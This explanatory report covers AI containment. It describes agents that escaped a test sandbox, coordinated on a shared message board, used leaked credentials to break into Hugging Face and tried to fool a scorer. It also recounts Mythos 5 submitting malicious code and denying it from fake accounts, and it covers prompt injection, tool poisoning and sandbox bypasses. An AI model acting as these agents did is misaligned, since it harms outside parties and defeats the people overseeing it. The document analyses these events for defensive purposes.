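If the AI is allowed to talk to people, one of them may be able to let it out. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, devised a game to test whether a person could resist being persuaded to do so. One player plays the AI, the other plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange text messages for two hours. According to the summary of the rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to release the AI. Real bribes and threats are forbidden, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking the whole time.

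Yudkowsky played the AI five times and won three, according to *AI-Box Experiment*, but the players agreed never to reveal how he won. Others have had mixed results. Tuxedage reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and says the original rules were lacking in several ways. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting.

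These games are weak evidence. There are few of them, the players are volunteers interested in the subject, and nothing bad happens if the gatekeeper gives in. Since the conversations are secret, nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might, for example, agree to lose because a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the gatekeeper to a prison guard and doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. Prison guards rarely choose to release prisoners, even very intelligent ones. A commenter on one of the games pointed out that a real gatekeeper could also think overnight and ask colleagues.

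However, a human plays the AI in these games, and a superintelligent system might be far more persuasive. The games were also a response to people who were certain they could never be persuaded to release an AI. Even a few losses by gatekeepers are a reason to doubt that certainty, though they don't show how often a trained gatekeeper would fail.

There is now much better evidence on how persuasive AI is in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

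The experiments didn't test whether an AI can get someone to break a security rule. Changing a person's mind about an issue is probably easier than getting a gatekeeper to do something he knows his job forbids. But the experiments show that a gatekeeper can't assume he would win an argument with a current model, let alone a superintelligent one.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers restricted an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Limits on the length and speed of messages, which Lampson might have recommended to prevent leaks, may therefore also make an AI less persuasive. But they would only reduce the risk, because an AI as persuasive as a coached expert is still a formidable opponent.

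The benefit of hiding facts about the gatekeeper from the AI is less clear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on personalised messages. In one study, messages that an AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while a large study by Hackenburg and others found only small effects. Hiding these facts may still help against other kinds of attack.

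A simpler precaution is to make sure the person who talks to the AI can't release it. The AI would then have to work through that person to persuade someone it has never spoken to, and his colleagues would know that he may have been manipulated.

### Designing the AI and its sandbox together

Russell and colleagues suggested in 2015 that researchers design an AI system and its container in parallel. The computability results support this, because they rule out a perfect check only for arbitrary programs, and a designer who controls both the system and its container can avoid such programs. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

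Suppose a company wants an agent to answer employees' questions about their pay. If the agent can write its own database commands, a checker has to judge any command the agent might write. The company could instead let the agent choose from 50 fixed queries, each limited to the records of the employee who is asking. Engineers can examine all 50 in advance. The agent won't be able to answer some unusual questions, but if none of the queries can fetch another employee's salary, no message can make the agent do so.

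The designers can also choose rules that are easier to check. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring a program to do something observable. For example, a short record is enough to confirm that an agent obtained a signed approval before its first change to a database, whereas watching the agent can't confirm that it will never misuse the database.

This approach has worked better for the software around AI models than for the models themselves. A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it is easy to prove that it will finish calculating each output. That doesn't prove the output is harmless, and nobody knows how to build a capable language model from parts proven to behave well. Companies also want one model to do thousands of different jobs, so they can't design it for a single sandbox. They can still choose the tools and permissions for each job, as the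 company with the payroll agent did.

The design also depends on knowing what the AI can do. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved sandbox escape tasks that earlier models had failed. A laboratory that puts a new model into a sandbox designed for an older one has to reconsider every assumption about what the model can't do.

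## Why did AI agents under test reach real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to go there. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for another way to get a good score. They reached the internet through a software service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's staff had caught agents misusing that service two weeks earlier and had let the test continue.

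The case has an unusually full public record. Hugging Face described the attack from the victim's side. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline, which is the main source for what happened inside its network. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices to read the agents' messages and reasoning.

### A hacking test with a package service

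The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Each task gives the agent a target program and one vulnerability. As in AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, the agent must retrieve a hidden "flag" to prove that it succeeded. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

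The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR estimates that the internal model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

The agents worked in software containers that were supposed to have no direct internet access. They still needed to install packages, so OpenAI gave them a package mirror that used JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents shared one login. The mirror became both a way out of the sandbox and a link between the agents.

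### Notes on a shared service

The trouble started in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a different missing file left a note on the service asking others to upload it.

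Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents didn't need to hack anything, because the login OpenAI had given them also let them store files.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly by posting what they had learned on the board. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

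Agents were already using Hugging Face without permission in May. On 13 May, an agent in an experiment that allowed filtered web access used a login token that somebody had exposed publicly. On 26 May, other agents used six such tokens to create a repository, then used one of the tokens to set up a small program on Hugging Face's site that relayed their traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but the May incidents show that the agents would use a stranger's credentials on a real company's site when they got stuck on a training task.

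### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package service. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

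It went on for another week, until the service failed late on 4 July, overloaded by the agents' traffic. Responders then found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline on 5 July, started a clean copy, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

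This repair fixed the flaw the agents had used but left them connected to a service that could reach the internet, so they needed only one more flaw to get back online. They were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the clean copy went into service, and had a new message board by the end of that day.

### The break-in

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead. The same day, agents got into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. The application ran CyberGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitGym, and the agents used it as a base with fewer restrictions.

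The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the tests. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, agents got past the boundary between the data that users upload to Hugging Face and the servers that process it, which gave them some of the company's own credentials. By 16:07 UTC they were running commands on those servers.

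They went from there to administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. In total, they ran code on 41 of the data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened a draft change to some of Hugging Face's private code, but it never reached the live service.

Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents took much less than they could have reached. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to a passage in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. This fits other evidence that the agents were focused on the test and had little interest in Hugging Face's business.

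### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security alerts. The company detected the attack through this triage and by correlating several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told the police.

The agents ran their first commands on a Saturday, and Hugging Face recorded their last action about 46 hours later, on Monday. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

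The investigators then had to analyze a log with more than 17,000 entries. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually have taken days. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

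Classifiers also obstructed METR's investigators when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack. OpenAI switched the classifiers off for them, but few victims could arrange that in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face advises companies to have a model ready that they can run themselves, and does not want providers to drop their safeguards. Approving defenders in advance could also work, but only for companies that apply before they need access.

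### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not whose system it was. The next day, as a customer, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe.

On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left on the package service, and used them to become administrators again. Agents also broke out of a software container and spread into OpenAI's cloud systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other stored secrets.

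While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker. For a week after the attack, neither company had known whose agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

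### Which barriers broke and which were missing

Some of the barriers in this case worked until an agent found a flaw in them. Others were weak or did not exist.

| Boundary | What went wrong | State of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Between one test agent and another | The agents could all store messages on the package service | Missing |
| Between the research network and the internet | Agents found new flaws in the package service | Defeated |
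| Between the sandbox and its virtual machine | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine | Defeated |
| Around the Modal customer's application | It asked for no login, and agents then took over its software container | Mostly missing |
| Around users' accounts at Hugging Face | Working logins were lying in public | Missing in practice |
| Between uploaded data and Hugging Face's servers | Agents exploited flaws in the processing software | Defeated |
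| Between Hugging Face's groups of machines | Credentials from one machine opened others | Weak |

The agents showed real skill in getting past the barriers. They found flaws that JFrog didn't know about, and Willison notes that the release notes for the repaired software credit eight vulnerabilities to OpenAI. A laboratory that tests such models has to assume that they will find unreported flaws.

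The missing barriers contributed just as much. An agent doesn't need to be good at hacking to leave a note on a shared service, and METR believes the agents on the board achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that once the agents were inside Hugging Face, they relied mostly on exposed credentials. It concludes that they used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

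OpenAI says its agents beat "hardened production environments". That description fits parts of their route, but a public login and an application without a password are not hardened. Some ordinary controls also worked. Modal's own platform stayed secure, OpenAI's firewall blocked the direct connection, and Hugging Face's permissions stopped one GPT-5.6 Sol agent from getting beyond the machine it had entered.

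Poor sandbox design is therefore a large part of the explanation. If the package service had held a fixed set of files and had no internet connection, the agents would have needed another way out. They might have found one, given what they did to the virtual machine and later to OpenAI's cloud systems. But they would have had to get past the network controls, which stopped the one direct attempt that OpenAI describes.

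### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents on 7 July. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board in the following week, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were at least 20,000 agents in all, no more than about 6% used the board that week.

Agents that were already on the board were far more likely to join. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. They were not a random sample, since most had come to the package service looking for ways to cheat. But a few discoveries could evidently redirect hundreds of agents within hours. One agent posted the working logins and later found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another was the first to run commands there.

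METR could read the reasoning that about 1,300 agents wrote out as they worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Many hoped that Hugging Face would hold the scorer's source code or records of other ExploitGym runs. Some also experimented with disguising parts of their own records to deceive the scorer rather than people.

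METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built that check, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating.

This differs slightly from OpenAI's account, in which the agents were looking for the answers. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail. Because many agents had several reasons, the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

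Sources disagree more sharply over whether the agents recognised what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's point fits the evidence, since one agent decided not to use a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. But METR's report contradicts the magazine's claim. METR found agents writing that the user had authorised only the target server and asking whether the attack was ethical, and one agent called the activity malicious and refused to join. Such doubts rarely stopped the others, at least in the samples of 10 to 30 transcripts that METR examined for this question.

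### Training that rewarded shortcuts

Reward hacking means earning a reward or a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is a form of the specification gaming that CAISI warned about. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so a model that is rewarded for cheating becomes more likely to cheat.

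OpenAI found this while training the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that had no setting for it. The agent took control of its own machine to change the time, and was also rewarded.

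OpenAI then searched the reasoning from earlier training runs for similar behaviour. It found that as training went on, agents had more often cheated, probed systems outside the task, and shared data with each other that they were not supposed to share. OpenAI adds that it is hard to draw the line in training between cheating and the clever shortcuts that users often want.

The dates support the training explanation. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had a message board and internet access through the package service, so the model may have learned in May and June that the service was worth exploring. Wiping the service on 6 July deleted the old messages but not anything the model had learned.

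The research model's training can't be the whole explanation, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That small share would show that Sol agents were less likely to join only if OpenAI had run similar numbers of agents on both models.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this part of the account. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. OpenAI's findings are easier to believe because they embarrass the company, but it may still have missed something worse.

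### Impossible tasks

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of its models has ever solved 198 of them (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, but it is hard to establish in advance whether a given program can be. The May incidents also started with tasks that an agent couldn't complete, although those tasks were unrelated to hacking.

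Part of the effect may come from longer running time, since an agent with an impossible task keeps going until its budget runs out instead of stopping when it finds a solution. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Some agents had budgets far larger than OpenAI's customers can buy.

Removing the impossible tasks would have made the attack much less likely, but it would not have fixed the underlying problem. People often give agents impossible jobs without realising it, and an agent should then stop and report that the job can't be done. The research model had instead learned to be highly persistent, and OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

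### Safeguards switched off for the test

OpenAI says its customers use these models with more protection. After the attack, it built a test to measure how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software it has in OpenAI's products. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

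The company ran these experiments itself and designed them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds. As a rough calculation, it would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent found the way into Hugging Face that hundreds of others then followed.

Evaluators have a good reason to turn off classifiers that block hacking when they are trying to measure hacking. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can watch an agent without changing its score. OpenAI says the system it has since installed to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI's staff had already received an alert about much the same behaviour on 27 June and let the run continue.

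### Warnings that people saw

Capita responded to its alarm too slowly. OpenAI's responders investigated theirs and correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but they judged it harmless. They may have felt that the source explained the traffic, since a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in two weeks later, because different agents carried it out using a clean copy of the package service. Resuming testing on 7 July looks like the more serious mistake. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, and its responders had known about the message board for ten days, yet it restarted the same kind of tests with the same service still attached. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

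Schneier asks why the government isn't charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. But Robert Morris released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. Schneier also suggests that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He is probably right that people were more forgiving because of who the attacker was. Hugging Face could not have known until 20 July that the attack was an accident.

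### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and was allowed to redact METR's report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report. It also admits that in making some judgement calls, it tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

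A more unusual weakness is that the investigators left most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The three investigators had six days on site to study more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR caught the model making several errors and says that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR noticed no case of the model lying but could not rule it out.

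A commenter on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US government investigators get after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR was grateful to have more access than outsiders usually get. But the commenter has a point, because the dates and topics OpenAI excluded include the early warnings, the training and the company's own response.

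### Accident or pattern?

OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the attack was an outlier. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. But in May, agents with a missing file had already built a message board, reached the internet and used strangers' logins on Hugging Face. On 19 July, after the attack, agents running a different model took over the package service again. METR adds that other companies' agents have reportedly set up improvised message boards too.

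The July attack arose from common testing conditions, though its scale may well have been unusual. Laboratories often test persistent agents with some safeguards off, any large test will include a few broken tasks, and agents need a source of software packages. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the attack the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. In the earlier GTG-1002 campaign, people still chose the targets. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of METR's investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

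## Can AI agents be contained on ordinary computers and networks?

OpenAI ran its July tests on machines it could rebuild and a network it controlled, and its agents still got out. Most agents work in places that are harder to control, such as a programmer's laptop, a browser already logged in to the user's accounts, or a company's internal systems. Agents can be only partly contained there. A sandbox can restrict an agent's commands to one folder and a few websites, but users have to make exceptions to get ordinary work done, and the agent can do harm with whatever access it still has.

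### What a coding agent can reach

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in her employer's online shop. The agent runs on her laptop with her permissions, so it can read the project, run commands, and use the keys stored on the laptop. Those keys give access to the company's code on GitHub, its cloud servers, and an account for publishing packages that other firms install.

She wants a change to one or two files, but the agent could also delete her documents, copy the customer database, shut down the shop or publish a faulty package. None of this requires an exploit, because these systems treat the agent's commands as hers. The agent starts with the kind of powerful rights that the intruder at Capita needed more than four hours to gain.

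### Narrowing its rights

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands in an optional sandbox. The table, based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, shows how the programmer could restrict her agent and what she would give up.

| Restriction | What it stops the agent's commands from doing | Work that fails or needs an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Write only to the project and a temporary folder | Deleting her documents or altering other programs | Tools that keep files elsewhere, including some for managing servers |
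| Read nothing else in her home folder | Reading her private files and stored keys | Tools that log in with those keys |
| Connect only to approved sites | Sending data to a stranger's server | Most database programs, and others that can't use the sandbox's proxy |
| See placeholders instead of real keys | Copying a key and passing it on | Some uploads to Amazon's cloud and, on a Mac, tools that read a key from a protected file |
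| Run no command outside the sandbox | Avoiding all the limits above | Docker and, on a Mac, some tools for GitHub and cloud services |
| Run the whole agent in a virtual machine | Reaching the laptop through tools that the command sandbox doesn't cover | Anything that needs her own desktop or browser |

With all six restrictions, the agent can still fix the bug but probably can't test the fix against the shop's database. She could let one test script run outside the sandbox, but if the script is in the project folder, the agent can rewrite it and then run it with her full rights. Running a small database of invented customers inside the sandbox would be safer.

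Some permissions allow more than they appear to. An agent may need to connect to GitHub to fetch code, but anyone can open a GitHub account, so the agent can also use that connection to send data out. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site a program requests but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use this to reach a site that isn't on the list of allowed sites.

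The programmer also has to know which files to protect, because sandboxed commands can by default read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The bug report might come from a stranger and contain an instruction for any AI agent to send the shop's settings to a certain address. This technique, called prompt injection, was used in the hijacking attacks that CAISI tested. It works because the model can't reliably distinguish the stranger's text from the programmer's request.

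The instructions can also be in a web page or a tool's description. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the security of the environments in which agents run. One of those papers examined 1,899 open-source servers that supply tools to agents and found malicious or misleading tool descriptions, known as tool poisoning, in 5.5% of them.

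A sandbox doesn't stop the model from following a hidden instruction, but it limits the consequences. If the stranger's address is not on the approved list, the settings stay on the laptop. The agent's job is to change the shop's code, so it could still add a backdoor, and somebody has to review its changes.

Filters can catch some injections. Agent-Sentry, for example, compares an agent's actions with its normal behaviour. In tests, it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs continue. If one run in 1,000 contained such an injection, then in 100,000 runs it would stop 94 attacks, miss six, and block about 4,900 harmless runs. A company might accept that many false alarms for agents that can move money, but most programmers would probably turn the filter off.

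### Approval prompts

Many agents ask users for approval before running a command or connecting to a new site. This protects users only if they read and understand the request. After dozens of harmless requests, they may approve the next one out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue.

The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents the sandbox partly as a way to interrupt users less. According to Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, the sandbox reduced prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. A study in Rashidi's review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

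None of these figures measures how often people approve harmful requests. A high approval rate wouldn't show that either, since most requests are harmless. To measure it, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approve.

A hurried approval can also have lasting effects. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a site lets the agent access it in future sessions too. A standing rule that allows a type of command also lets the agent rerun that command outside the sandbox without asking. PORTICO, an experimental system described in Rashidi's review, withdraws each permission when the subtask that needed it ends.

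Some users try to avoid prompts by listing forbidden commands and allowing everything else. This works badly because different commands can have the same effect. Researchers tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and could bypass between 69.0% and 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. A sandbox enforced by the operating system is stronger because it blocks the deletion of a file whichever command is used.

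### Claude Code and Codex compared

OpenAI's Codex has a similar sandbox but stricter defaults. The table compares the October documentation for Claude Code with the May and June 2026 documentation for Codex, which may have changed since.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands by default | Off | On |
| Internet access for sandboxed commands | No site until the user or a setting allows it | Off by default |
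| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Usually the project |
| Who can approve exceptions | The user or, in one mode, a classifier model | The user or, if she chooses, a reviewer agent |
| Least restricted mode | Commands can leave the sandbox without a prompt | "Full access", with no sandbox and no prompts |

Defaults matter because many people never change them. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, the agent runs commands without it by default. A programmer who thinks she has turned the sandbox on may therefore have no protection. Users can make Claude Code refuse to start in that case, as METR's stricter test platform does.

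Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows. OpenAI developed one for Codex and describes the same trade-off as on other systems: loose limits on writing files are unsafe, while tight ones lead to constant requests for approval.

Using a model as the reviewer avoids the problem of human boredom, but the model can misjudge a request, and an attacker can write hidden instructions for it too. The documentation describes what the two products should do but doesn't show which would stop more attacks.

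### When a trusted program acts on the agent's files

An agent can sometimes get around a sandbox without breaking it. It writes a file in the project folder, which it is allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later reads the file and runs a command from it. That command runs with the user's full permissions.

Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, reports that in July 2026 the company Pillar Security described weaknesses of this kind in Codex, the code editor Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In Cursor, the agent could add a command to a settings file, and the editor ran the command when the agent finished its turn. Cursor has since fixed this.

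Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to many files that other programs run automatically, such as the scripts a command line runs when it starts. Users can't exempt any of these files, so a few legitimate operations fail, including some attempts to merge two versions of a project. Blocking these writes is useful, but the list of files can cover only the programs its designers thought of. It also doesn't protect a user who runs the agent's new code in her own terminal.

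The agent's own software can be the trusted program that has the security flaw. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both now fixed. When a user opened an untrusted project, one flaw could let the project's code run and the other could leak the user's keys, both before the user had decided whether to trust the project.

### Browsers and company systems

Limits on file access do little to contain an agent that can use a browser. If the programmer is logged in to her email, bank and employer's accounts there, the agent can act as her on all of them. A separate browser profile logged in only to the accounts the task requires would reduce the danger, but the agent then couldn't do tasks that need her other accounts.

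ceLLMate, an experimental sandbox for browser agents, checks network requests instead of clicks, since a website can't change anything on its servers until a request reaches them. In principle, a rule could let an agent read messages but block the requests that send them. Browser agents have a timing problem as well. A page can change between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it clicks, so the agent may approve something it never saw. Researchers found this weakness in ten open-source browser agents.

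Companies can impose limits that individual users can't easily relax. Anthropic lets administrators require the sandbox and lock the list of approved sites. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, blocks some sites, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also has Codex read web pages from OpenAI's cache. This should make it harder for an agent to leak data through the addresses it requests, though a cached page can still contain hidden instructions.

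These settings apply to the agent on the programmer's laptop. If the agent uses her account, the company's servers still can't distinguish its commands from hers. Giving the agent its own account with fewer rights would fix that and leave a clearer record, but somebody has to decide which rights it needs and update them as its work changes.

### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

In July 2026 AISI found out by accident what some agents would do with open internet access. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines, but AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' classifiers that block hacking. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour.

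AISI then used software and expert review to search the records of all the runs, and counted each distinct action that went beyond the test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 runs. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project.

Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten actions, out of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35 (3%). The other five models had no such actions in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

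In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook a public software project for part of the exercise. It proposed malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and backed up the denial from a second fake account. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

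The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. The most important differences from normal use are that people rarely ask a coding agent to hack something and usually can't switch the classifiers off. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also exceeded their limits in correctly configured runs. The 21% figure therefore does not estimate how often a coding agent will attack strangers, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

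Other conditions were more ordinary. The programmer's laptop probably has open internet access too. She may set an impossible task, she won't list everything the agent must not do, and probably nobody will watch it work.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) later repeated the main case in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 usually recognised that an attack would harm somebody when they asked it directly, but it attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

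Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0–8%. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% of runs or less, but they were also much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had really improved. The tests covered only hacking challenges, with classifiers off, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply to other work.

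A benchmark in Rashidi's review comes closer to everyday use. Researchers gave four agent products 500 ordinary tasks, using six models and about 7,500 runs, and counted actions that nobody had requested. When they removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The tasks were harmless and the actions were far milder than the attacks on AISI's ranges, but the results suggest that programmers should state a task's limits explicitly rather than rely on the agent to work them out. A sandbox may not help, because the agent can exceed its task using only rights it already has.

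### Which protections have researchers tested together?

The programmer would probably use several protections at once, and their combined effect is hard to predict. Suppose a sandbox stops 90% of attacks and a set of permission rules also stops 90%. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they fail against the same attacks, 10% do. Testing each one separately can't show which is the case.

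Rashidi found that researchers have mostly tested isolation and access control separately. The review includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none compares the two on the same attacks. None of these papers tested its defence against the bypasses that defeated most of the lists of forbidden commands. The access-control papers also didn't test whether their rules would prevent unrequested actions, and the enforcement methods all assume that the rules contain no mistakes.

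Researchers have tested some combinations within a single system. Agent-Sentry's result comes from combining a classifier, fixed rules and a language model for unclear cases. Another group combined three defences against acting on outdated information, but the share of runs with this flaw fell only modestly, from 12% to 8%.

The review is a preprint by a single author, who acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive. Some of the missing comparisons may therefore exist elsewhere, and companies may have run tests that they haven't published.

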